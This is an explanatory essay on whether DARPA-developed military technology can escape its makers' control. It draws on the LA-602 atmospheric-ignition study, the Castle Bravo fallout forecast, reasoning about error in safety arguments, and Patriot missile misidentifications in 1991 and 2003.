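# Whether military technology can outrun the agency that develops it, and how control can be kept

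## DARPA and the question of losing control

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the US Department of Defense's agency for high-risk research, meant to keep the United States ahead of its rivals. It helped fund stealth aircraft, precision-guided weapons and the computer network that became the internet. In 2015 the journalist Annie Jacobsen published a history of the agency, *The Pentagon's Brain*. In an extract that ran in Time, she asked whether DARPA's pursuit of military advantage might create "an unexpected competitor that becomes its own worst enemy", a machine more intelligent than people that nobody could stop.

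The people Jacobsen quoted differed in what they feared. Stephen Hawking and several colleagues had written in 2014 that the short-term impact of artificial intelligence would depend on who controls it, and the long-term impact on whether anyone can control it. Steve Omohundro, a physicist who works on AI, thought that an arms race in autonomous weapons had already begun. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, had argued before the United Nations that no weapon should choose its own human targets. He gave Jacobsen a list of more ordinary risks, none of which requires a machine smarter than its makers: coding errors, malfunctions, poor communications, enemy cyberattacks, and failures between operator and machine.

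Garrett Kenyon, whom Jacobsen visited at Los Alamos National Laboratory, doubted that the machines were ready. His team was simulating the primate visual system on a supercomputer, hoping to learn how brains recognize things. He told her that until someone worked that out, "computers are blind". He called robot assassins "a very bad idea" on technical, moral and political grounds, though he guessed that true artificial intelligence was not far away.

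Advances in machine vision have since made Kenyon's remark outdated. The Pentagon adopted computer vision, software that identifies objects in an image. A guest of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, recalled a demonstration in which such software labeled the motorbike, the baskets and the marketplace in a James Bond chase, and added that the task was hard then and still is. DARPA's current director, Stephen Winchell, was previously chief engineer of Project Maven, the Pentagon effort that applied computer vision to drone footage. Kenyon meant recognition that involves understanding, and people still dispute whether any program has that. But a weapon doesn't need such understanding to attack a truck, because its onboard software only has to label something as a truck, correctly or not.

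Jacobsen's book is uneven evidence for her fear. Ann Finkbeiner, a science writer who had done her own reporting on the Pentagon's academic advisers, reviewed it for *Nature* and found some of its stories solid, such as the one about SIMNET, a networked war game that DARPA built in the 1980s. But she wrote that where secrecy left gaps, Jacobsen set facts side by side and trusted readers to connect them. One example she gave is a passage that moves from research on regrowing limbs to speculation about hunter-killer robots. Finkbeiner called this way of arguing unconvincing in non-fiction. The *Time* extract makes a similar leap, from thought-controlled artificial arms for wounded soldiers to autonomous killing machines. Finkbeiner also complained that Jacobsen never asks how DARPA stays ahead of the next war, or what drawbacks its flexibility has.

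Even so, Finkbeiner took seriously the worry, which she quoted, that a technology born with the agency's help "may itself outstrip DARPA as it is unleashed into the world". Jacobsen's book does not establish that this is happening. Testing the claim requires better-documented cases and a clearer definition of "outstrip" than Jacobsen gave.

### How DARPA works

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. In February 1958 the Department of Defense set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, separate from the laboratories of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and added "Defense" to the name in 1972. The agency's first large programs were VELA, which developed ways to detect nuclear tests, and DEFENDER, which worked on defenses against missiles. The agency also backed a 1958 meeting at which, Finkbeiner recounts, the physicist Nick Christofilos proposed setting off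 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere to see whether the Earth's magnetic field would trap enough electrons to stop incoming warheads. The United States ran the test that year, and the electrons lingered for weeks.

DARPA states its mission as "to create and prevent technological surprise". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), a briefing for lawmakers, quotes the agency's 2019 strategy: "The best way to prevent technological surprise is to create it". On that view, DARPA protects the country from a dangerous technology by building it first, so a warning that a line of research is dangerous can also be a reason to pursue it.

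DARPA has a small staff, with a little over 200 government employees in 2021, about 100 of them program managers. It hires program managers for three to five years, and roughly a quarter of them leave each year. A program manager thinks up a program, chooses who will carry it out, sets milestones and can propose ending the work if the results disappoint. Managers don't have to consult outside reviewers, but the head of their office and the director must approve starting or ending a project. DARPA runs no laboratories. In fiscal 2020, companies performed 62 percent of its research by value and universities 18 percent. Congress gave it $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026, and the president has asked for $5.039 billion for 2027, about 17 percent more.

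DARPA expects many projects to fail, and most of the failures that the Congressional Research Service lists are projects that achieved too little. In the 1970s the agency paid for research on telepathy for spying. It supported a "mechanical elephant" for the jungles of Vietnam until the agency's director, who thought the project foolish, ended it. In 2011 a hypersonic test vehicle lost much of its outer shell and exploded nine minutes into a planned half-hour flight.

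Critics of Total Information Awareness, by contrast, feared that it would work. The program aimed to search a huge database for signs of terrorist plans. Members of Congress and civil liberties groups objected to its effect on Americans' privacy, and in 2003 Congress restricted its funds. Both Total Information Awareness and the elephant were easy to halt because they still depended on DARPA's budget.

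### What control means

Controlling a technology means being able to predict what it will do, observe it, stop or redirect it, and decide who has it. Losing one or more of these abilities is a loss of control. When a bomb explodes with twice the expected force, its owner has failed to predict what it would do, even if it never left the owner's possession. A stolen missile design may perform exactly as its engineers calculated, but its owner can no longer decide who has it. A drone that loses its radio link may keep following its program while the operator can neither watch it nor call it back.

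This is broader than the usual meaning in writing about AI. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, survey that literature and find that it seldom defines control. They quote one definition, from Somani and colleagues (2025), in which loss of control occurs when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI well enough, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. That definition covers Jacobsen's runaway machine but not the oversized bomb, the stolen design or a homing missile that locks onto the wrong ship, since none of these involves a general-purpose AI. It also requires harm, whereas under the four abilities an operator who cannot recall a drone has lost control of it even if the drone lands safely.

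Chin and colleagues object instead that such definitions focus on the machine and neglect what people want. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their account, an organization has control if it can set and revise its goals; if it can repeatedly sense what is going on, decide, and intervene; if its responses are strong and varied enough for whatever gets in the way; and if the goals of its parts fit the goals of the whole. Observing and stopping a technology correspond fairly well to their sensing and intervening. Deciding who has the technology has no obvious counterpart, which is a serious omission for military technology because a weapon that works perfectly is dangerous in the wrong hands.

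They argue that control is always relative to somebody and comes at different levels, which a list of abilities can hide. One group can therefore lose control while another keeps it. For example, DARPA may have no say over a missile that the Navy commands without difficulty. They also conclude that people can lose control through AI that is far short of superintelligence, even if the AI gains no control itself.

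### What DARPA gives up at the handover

DARPA funds the early stages of a weapon's development, which the Pentagon classes as basic research, applied research and advanced technology development. Others, usually the armed services, build full prototypes and engineer the finished system. Jacobsen told Brosnahan in *DARPA*, a 2018 interview for the US broadcaster PBS, that the agency deploys no weapons itself, and that its partners in the services and the intelligence agencies test what it gives them and make the final decision.

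The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile is an example of a smooth handover from DARPA to the military services. Steven Walker (2017), then DARPA's acting director, told a Senate subcommittee that the agency had completed test flights in close collaboration with the Navy and that the missile was on course for early deployment in fiscal 2018. Once it is deployed, the services decide how to use it and when to change it. For autonomous systems, the Pentagon is rebuilding the organization that receives them. On September 30, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* does not include DARPA in its list of organizations to watch.

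All four of DARPA's abilities weaken at this point, even before anything has gone wrong. The agency loses the power to stop a program when it hands over the budget line. Its ability to predict suffers because the people who understood the early results leave. A manager on a four-year term has often left before a service fields the product, and some critics say these short terms deprive the agency of its institutional memory.

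DARPA keeps poor records of what becomes of its work. In *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014. GAO could not reliably say how many had reached military users, because DARPA defined and tracked such outcomes inconsistently. It had raised a similar complaint in 1974. GAO also found that DARPA treated handing technology over to those users as a secondary priority and left it to program managers with little training for it. It recommended regular reviews of each program's handover plans and more training. The Pentagon declined, and GAO closed both recommendations as not implemented.

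GAO was concerned about useful technology that nobody adopts, which is nearly the opposite of Jacobsen's concern. The gap in the records matters for both. An agency that cannot tell which of its programs reached a user will struggle to notice that one reached the wrong user. Congress gave up one of its own sources of information in 2015, when it repealed the requirement that DARPA send it a strategic plan every two years, including the agency's plans for passing technologies on.

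Control over who has a technology is more widely dispersed than any other kind of control. Companies and universities do the research and keep the know-how, and DARPA considers it a success when its inventions enter civilian use, as satellite navigation receivers and speech recognition did. The Institute for Progress wrote *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (2023) in reply to the agency's request for advice on the ethical and social implications of its work. The paper argues that developing technology is getting cheaper for both states and non-state groups, and that DARPA therefore needs effective safeguards against misuse of what it creates.

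DARPA can lose control of a technology without the United States losing control of it. The services have their own tests, commanders and legal reviews, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy binds them. Most handovers follow the system Congress designed. The line between developer and user has not always been clear, however. Jacobsen and Weinberger, whose *The Imagineers of War* is another history of the agency, both trace Agent Orange, the herbicide that US forces sprayed over Vietnam, to DARPA. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agency has at times developed systems for direct use in a war already under way. Because DARPA hands its technologies over, it has its best chance to shape them early, when it knows least about what they will become.

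A dispute over a program called Insect Allies shows how hard that is. DARPA wanted insects to carry viruses that would alter the traits of crops within a single growing season, so that the country could respond quickly to drought, disease or attack. In 2018 a group of scientists and lawyers objected in the journal *Science*. They argued that a simplified version of the method would yield a fast-acting weapon against almost any crop, and that other countries might see the program as a breach of the treaty that bans biological weapons. DARPA answered that the work would end with demonstrations inside secure greenhouses, that it was not funding any open release, and that its plans had included regulators from the start. This is a good answer to whether DARPA could contain its own insects, but it does not address what others could do with the method.

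### Autonomous weapons and four ways to be outstripped

Jacobsen's question is largely about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, described autonomy more generally to CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, saying it "is about delegating to an entity" the ability to form its own courses of action. AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and DARPA's next step is combat beyond visual range. An aircraft that maneuvers by itself but fires only on a person's order is not an autonomous weapon by the definition above.

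Specialists describe the human role by its position relative to the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds unless a person vetoes the attack, and the veto is useful only if that person can see what the weapon is about to do and has time to react. With a human out of the loop, no one is involved in the attack after launch. Many who want limits on such weapons ask instead for "meaningful human control", a disputed standard for how much human understanding and influence an attack requires. A soldier who approves every target after a two-second glance is in the loop but might not meet that standard.

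Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and calls for updating the department's definitions.

With these terms in place, "outstrip" turns out to cover four different events:

- Effects exceed the forecast: the technology does what its makers intended, but on a scale they failed to predict, as in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954.
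- A system acts outside its makers' intent: it chooses a target or takes a step that nobody meant it to, and its operators may be unable to stop it in time.
- Others obtain the technology: a rival state, a criminal group or a private buyer gets hold of it, and its makers no longer decide who has it.
- Rules fall behind capability: the technology can do things that law and policy do not yet address, so nobody has clear authority to stop it or to say who may have it.

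Jacobsen's unstoppable opponent would be an extreme case of a system acting outside its makers' intent. The other events can happen with a technology that has no intelligence, and a single project can raise concerns about more than one of them. For example, critics of Insect Allies feared that others would turn the method into a weapon, and also complained that hardly anyone had discussed the regulatory obstacles to using it on farms.

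## Safety margins and forecasts that proved wrong

A safety margin is the distance between what developers of a dangerous technology are doing and the point beyond which they could not recover. People who ask how close DARPA can get to "the line" are asking how small that margin can safely be. Developers can sometimes locate the line by measuring it or approaching it in small steps. When they could find it for certain only by crossing it, they have to rely on calculation.

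### When there is time to intervene

The simplest kind of line is a matter of time. A person can prevent a harm only if this condition holds:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm

In a hypothetical test, an experimental drone veers off course and will leave the empty test range in 8 seconds. Its operator needs 2 seconds to notice, 5 seconds to decide whether to end the flight, and 2 seconds to send the command and have it take effect. This takes 9 seconds in total, so the drone comes down outside the range even though the operator has the authority to stop it and a working switch.

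If software made the decision in half a second, the total would fall to 4.5 seconds, leaving 3.5 seconds to spare. The same reasoning underlies automatic recovery systems in aircraft. People would still choose whether to fly and under what conditions the software would end a flight, but no person would make the decision to end it. An operator who could see that the drone's position reading was wrong would have no chance to overrule the software.

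Automation is one remedy, but a slower drone or a wider strip of empty land around the range would also help. At half the speed, the drone would take 16 seconds to reach the boundary, and the operator would have 7 seconds to spare. These alternatives reduce performance or require more space, and armed forces under pressure to act faster than an enemy may be unwilling to accept them.

The condition also has to hold when circumstances are worse than usual. An operator watching six drones may need 6 seconds to notice what would normally take 2, and an average response time doesn't show that delay. The 8 seconds is also a forecast. If a tailwind cuts it to 4, even the automated system is too slow, because it needs 4.5.

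Nobody can intervene in a nuclear test once the device has fired, so any control people have over the explosion depends on predicting it correctly beforehand.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The physicist Edward Teller raised the most extreme version of this problem in 1942, early in the American effort to build an atomic bomb. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) recounts his suggestion that the heat of a fission bomb might fuse hydrogen in the air and water into helium. The fusion would release more heat and set off more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* repeats a remark attributed to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that risk.

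Teller assigned the problem to another physicist, Emil Konopinski. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1991 interview that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible" and had settled the question. (A physics forum user, undefined314, quotes the interview.) The conclusion in the written calculation is more qualified than Bethe remembered. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report, LA-602, which Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico, took place in 1945, so any assurance the physicists had before the test came from earlier work.

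They compared how fast heated air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. Suppose a bomb heats a region of air until its nuclei collide hard enough to react. The reaction will spread only if gains exceed losses in each new region it reaches. Reactions between nitrogen nuclei add energy by throwing out fast particles that heat the surrounding air. The air loses energy mainly through electrons, which pick up a share of it and radiate it away when they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction stops by itself.

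Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other at such energies, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. In their most pessimistic case, every collision between two nitrogen nuclei produced a reaction. They assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electron volts and that all of this energy stayed where it was released. They also considered the steam that an explosion might raise over the ocean, which would add hydrogen to the air, and concluded that reactions between hydrogen and nitrogen could not add much to the danger.

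Even so, the calculated energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, and they concluded that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". The "safety factor", the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, still worried them. At extremely high temperatures, it falls to only about 2.5 at one point. Losses of that size would still stop the reaction, but the margin is small when everyone's survival depends on the calculation. The true margin was presumably larger, since they had deliberately overstated the gains. They could not say how much larger without measuring the reaction, which they recommended doing.

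Besides the energy balance, they considered whether a bomb could heat enough air to start the process, using as their example a sphere about 57 meters in radius. By their figures, a fission bomb would need to burn well over a thousand tons of nuclear material, even at perfect efficiency, to bring that much air to the dangerous temperature. A hydrogen bomb worried them more, because less of its energy would escape as radiation. But in a large enough ball of hot air, escaping light collides with electrons and carries away some of their energy. They estimated that this loss would stop any reaction within a few hundred meters.

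These arguments partly support one another. If nitrogen turned out to be more reactive than they had assumed, a bomb would still probably be too small to start the fire, and if a bomb were big enough, escaping light would still carry the energy away. They admitted a remote possibility that some more complicated form of burning might sustain itself. They also warned that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred meters might cause catastrophic contamination of the atmosphere worldwide. They ended by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and its experimental foundations were unsatisfactory.

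The United States and other countries later exploded far larger bombs, and the atmosphere did not ignite. This confirms the conclusion that it would not, but it is little evidence of how wide the safety margin was.

### Castle Bravo

Eight years after LA-602, a forecast from the same laboratory proved wrong. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb design, in a test named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos designed the device, and a joint military and civilian task force fired it. Both LA-602 and Bravo predate DARPA. Bravo released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons), still the record for an American test. That was roughly twice what the designers had calculated, according to *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024).

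The usual explanation is that the designers misunderstood their fuel. Lithium has two stable forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, the nucleus splits and yields tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Lithium-7 does this only when the neutron is very fast. On this account, the designers treated the lithium-7 in the bomb as nearly inert and did not expect the large amount of tritium it produced.

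Bates and Chadwick, who both work at Los Alamos, call this explanation false, though they grant that it has a plausible basis. A paper published on the day of the test put the likelihood of one reaction that turns lithium-7 into tritium at about a seventh of the modern value, and by July the laboratory had raised its estimate more than sixfold. But when they ran the Bravo design through modern computer codes, they found that lithium-7 had contributed little to the yield. At their request, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the other American weapons design laboratory, checked this with Livermore's own codes and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suggest that the designers may have had the wrong equations for how the bomb's materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, but they concede that the full reason may never be known.

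Their article reports the result of these calculations but does not print them, so outsiders have to take it partly on trust. It is still better evidence than the recollection and the coincidence in timing behind the older story. If the article is right, the people responsible for the bomb misjudged its yield by a factor of two, and their successors misunderstood the reason for decades.

The misjudged yield was also not the main reason that people were hurt. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) reach this conclusion in *Castle Bravo*, a detailed official history. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014), like most popular accounts, attributes what it calls the largest US nuclear contamination accident to miscalculation of the yield. But eleven days before the test, the designers had given the task force an upper limit about as large as the actual yield. They did not expect a yield that large, but they said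 that safety planning should allow for it. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, kept aircraft at a distance based on a still larger explosion, and Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives.

The planners badly misjudged the shape of the cloud. Fallout is debris that becomes radioactive in the explosion and drifts back to the ground, so a forecast of where it will land depends on where the debris starts. The planners assumed a column 15 miles wide, reaching up to the base of the stratosphere. They expected any debris above that to stay aloft long enough, and spread thinly enough, to be fairly harmless when it landed. But the top of the cloud spread to about 100 miles across, and it was full of pulverized coral from the reef. Some grains were at least half a millimeter wide and fell quickly.

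The planners took care to include safety margins. They allowed for 12 hours of significant fallout where experience suggested 6. They included particles down to 70 micrometers, although earlier studies had stopped at 100, and this alone doubled the area they treated as dangerous. They also widened the expected path of the debris. But they kept the same basic model of the cloud when they made these allowances. When Kunkle and Ristvet redraw the forecast with a cloud of roughly the true width, the danger area includes the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Rongerik.

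Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that Bravo would have contaminated those atolls even at its smaller design yield. Castle Union, another test in the same series, released 7 megatons, and within ten minutes its cloud was 45 miles across and still growing fast.

Within five hours of the explosion, potentially lethal fallout had begun to land on the uninhabited northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, and it continued for another 12 hours. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, and the task force had to evacuate Rongerik, Rongelap and Utirik atolls. Fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. Evacuation after the explosion was too slow to protect the islanders, because the harm arrived within hours and a photograph taken on Utirik two days after the test shows people still waiting to leave. The task force could have acted in time only by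 moving them beforehand, as it had moved the people of Ujelang Atoll before its first multi-megaton test in 1952.

The earlier Ivy Mike test released 10.4 megatons, but scientists who looked for its fallout could account for only about 5 percent of the debris. They inferred that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere. Planners for the 1954 series took the missing fallout as a sign that the precautions for Mike had been excessive. With budgets tight, they set out to avoid evacuating anyone.

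Harold Plank, the scientist who directed the aircraft that sampled the cloud from the Mike test, had seen a hint of the trouble. He reported in July 1953 that some fallout might have come from the stratosphere. The planners calculated that such particles would take more than 12 hours to land and would by then be too weak and scattered to matter, so they treated the question as academic.

Experts had also examined stranger dangers. Before the Mike test, oceanographers and engineers met in Chicago to consider whether the explosion could trigger an underwater landslide and a tsunami. An Air Force officer and an astronomer studied whether dust from large bombs could cool the Earth. A Navy weather officer proposed that a big explosion might start a typhoon. None of these happened. The weather officer also argued that debris would stay trapped in the stratosphere, and he urged the task force to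 worry less about wind direction. The task force refused, but its fallout forecast still relied on the mistaken assumption that the debris would stay trapped.

Kunkle and Ristvet have a stake in this history, since they worked for Los Alamos and a Pentagon agency. Much of their evidence comes from records that the task force kept partly to protect the government against legal claims. They reject, for example, an Air Force officer's claim that scaling up the fallout from a small Nevada test would have shown the danger in advance. But they support this by reproducing such a calculation from several months before Bravo, which put the fallout well away from the inhabited islands. Later measurements also support their account of the cloud. Ships sampled the open ocean after the Castle Yankee test in May 1954, and the fallout pattern matched a model in which most of the debris came from the top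 of the cloud.

Of the four abilities, the task force lost the ability to predict. It could watch the cloud from aircraft, and it could cancel the test until the moment of firing. It didn't cancel because it had forecast that the islands would be safe.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

A forecast with generous margins can therefore still fail, because the margins are adequate only if the rest of the reasoning is right. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) develops this point into a general argument about catastrophic risk. Suppose that a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. The paper argues that this figure is the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs to know the overall chance of disaster, which takes into account the possibility that the argument is flawed.

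They write this with a standard rule of probability. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". The first product multiplies the risk if the reasoning holds by the chance that it holds, and the second does the same for the case where the reasoning fails.

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a weapons experiment at one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious error, and if it does, the risk is 1 percent. The chance of an error contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, to the total risk, while the chance that the report is sound contributes only about one in a billion. The total is therefore almost exactly one in 100,000, about ten thousand times the figure in the report. Because nearly all of the risk comes from the chance of an error,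 refining the report's estimate to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

Ord and colleagues think that one in a thousand may underestimate the chance of a serious error in the report. They cite an analysis of biomedical journals which estimated that, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted. Hospitals give the wrong dose in about 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. These are loose comparisons for a physics safety study, but they make error rates near one in a billion hard to believe.

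Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into three kinds. A calculation can go wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A model can leave out something important. The background theory can also be mistaken, as when Lord Kelvin underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating it. An argument is sound only if it avoids all three, so a long argument has many chances to fail.

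Their main example of a mistaken model is Castle Bravo, and they give the lithium-7 explanation that Bates and Chadwick have since rejected. Their general argument still holds, because experienced physicists did get a dangerous experiment wrong at Bravo, and the fallout forecast is a better-documented example of a faulty model than the supposed lithium-7 error.

They also describe a case in which nothing went wrong. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, began operating, physicists considered whether it might create a hypothetical form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis had around 30 steps, and if each had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent.

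After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They repaired the argument and arrived at an even lower figure, less than one in a trillion per year. An experiment can therefore be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. This matters for the formula because the second product depends on how dangerous the experiment would be if the argument failed, and nobody has a good way to estimate that.

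The result in the invented example depends heavily on the figure of 1 percent. If the risk given an error were one in a million, the total would be only about two in a billion, and the report's original estimate would be nearly right. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate, so they put the burden of proof on whoever claims it is small. They apply this test to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which some people feared would create a black hole. A disaster would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. Suppose society would tolerate an expected loss of 1,000 lives, and the safety argument had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing an error. The risk given an error would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they see no evidence for a number that low. They stress that these figures are illustrations.

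The formula is most useful for challenging very small probability estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. No human argument is reliable enough to justify so low an estimate of the overall risk. The article also quotes the physicist Lisa Randall, who said in a different context that a prediction of low risk means nothing if the uncertainty in its assumptions is much greater.

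### Whether the argument would forbid all research

One objection is that this reasoning would require a cautious government to ban every experiment, because any safety argument might be wrong and so every experiment has some unknown chance of ending the world. Ord and colleagues reply with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way a falling pencil could destroy the world, so the world is just as likely to end because the pencil was not dropped, and the two remote possibilities cancel out.

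That works for pencils but less well for weapons, because a nuclear test can cause harm in a known way and the dispute is about how much. DARPA's case for building a dangerous technology before a rival does also rests on a forecast, and the reasoning behind that forecast deserves as much suspicion as the reasoning in the safety report.

A better reply to the objection is that the correction hardly matters for most research. Ord and colleagues note that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, unlike the same added chance of a house fire. If a prototype vehicle could at worst injure its test crew, its developers can use ordinary safety estimates. Ordinary estimates also work when the estimated risk is already high, since a small chance of error barely changes a risk of 10 percent. The argument applies to the rare project whose worst outcome would be enormous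 and, according to its defenders, is almost impossible.

When a report puts a risk at one in a billion, the real risk could be far higher but only very slightly lower. Critics might also say that an error could just as easily mean that the real risk is lower, which would be right for a moderate estimate but not for one so close to zero.

Developers can use independent review to reduce the chance of error, even for the rare dangerous project. In the invented example, a second team might reach the same conclusion by a different route, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being wrong. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first team's, the chance that both arguments fail is one in 100,000. If the risk in that event is still 1 percent, the total risk falls to about one in 10 million, a hundredth of what it was. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that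 one team try to show that the danger is real while another assesses it neutrally. They believe such methods could often cut the probability of error by several orders of magnitude.

The benefit of review depends on the reviewers being independent. Two teams that make the same wrong assumptions about a mushroom cloud will reach the same wrong answer. The developers also have to act on what the reviewers find. Review is supposed to produce dissent like Plank's remark about the stratosphere, but the planners answered him with a calculation that made the same mistake about how fast the debris would fall.

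Staged tests are the other way to reduce forecast error. Developers start small, compare the result with the forecast, and take the next step only if the two agree, as in flight tests of new aircraft. This works when a failure in the smaller test would be survivable and the test would reveal the same flaw as a full-scale one. A forecast of catastrophe should therefore also predict smaller, more common accidents, so that people can check it against experience.

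Ivy Mike was in effect a stage on the way to Bravo, and its results were misleading. The device performed about as expected and harmed nobody on the neighboring islands, but most of the fallout was missing. The scientists had a theory about where it had gone, and the next test depended on that theory before anyone had checked it. A stricter rule would have treated the missing debris as a failed prediction and kept the evacuation in place until someone could explain it. The measurement that would have settled the matter came in 1956, when aircraft flew through the clouds of later bombs and recorded radiation five to ten times stronger in the head of the cloud than in the stem.

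## Autonomous weapons that misjudge their targets

Castle Bravo's planners had to predict what an explosion would do, while the makers of an autonomous weapon have to predict which objects it will attack in places and circumstances they have never seen. If they get this wrong, the weapon can follow its software exactly and still kill people nobody meant it to attack.

Programmers have to translate an intention into measurements and rules before they can put it into software. An officer may want to destroy missiles that are attacking his radar, but the software contains a description of an object that is fast, descending, heading for the radar and not identifying itself as friendly. Most objects that fit the description may well be missiles, but a friendly jet coming in to land with a broken transponder fits it too.

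Testing reveals a fault in a weapon only if the testers think to include the conditions that trigger it. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army's Patriot air defense system failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. In *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Ding (2024) attributes the failure to a timing error. The longer the computer ran without a restart, the less precisely it tracked incoming missiles. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would leave the computer running for so long.

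Every copy of a weapon also has the same faults. Two batteries that run identical software on the same radar data will make the same mistake, so a commander learns nothing new when the second agrees with the first.

The usual safeguard is an operator who can overrule the machine. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has studied Patriot since the late 1970s and doubts that this works as well as its designers assume. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes "automation bias", an unwarranted reliance on machines that leads people to monitor them less and accept their recommendations. Operators have little reason to expect an error from a system they have seen be right hundreds of times.

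### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorizes the shot, which puts a human in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, its main job was to shoot down ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

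At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent to its base in Kuwait when a symbol appeared on the radar display of an American Patriot battery. The symbol indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly toward the battery's crew, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed both men on board the Tornado, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator (Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*).

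The display showed the crew the software's conclusion without indicating that it was doubtful. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that the battery had successfully engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before. They had a minute to act, which was probably too short to find out what the symbol stood for. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

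Several faults left the battery without the information that would have saved the aircraft. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had failed, most likely because it lost power, and that the cockpit gave no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation in the sense that the battery was working alone, but a person still decided to fire.

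Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

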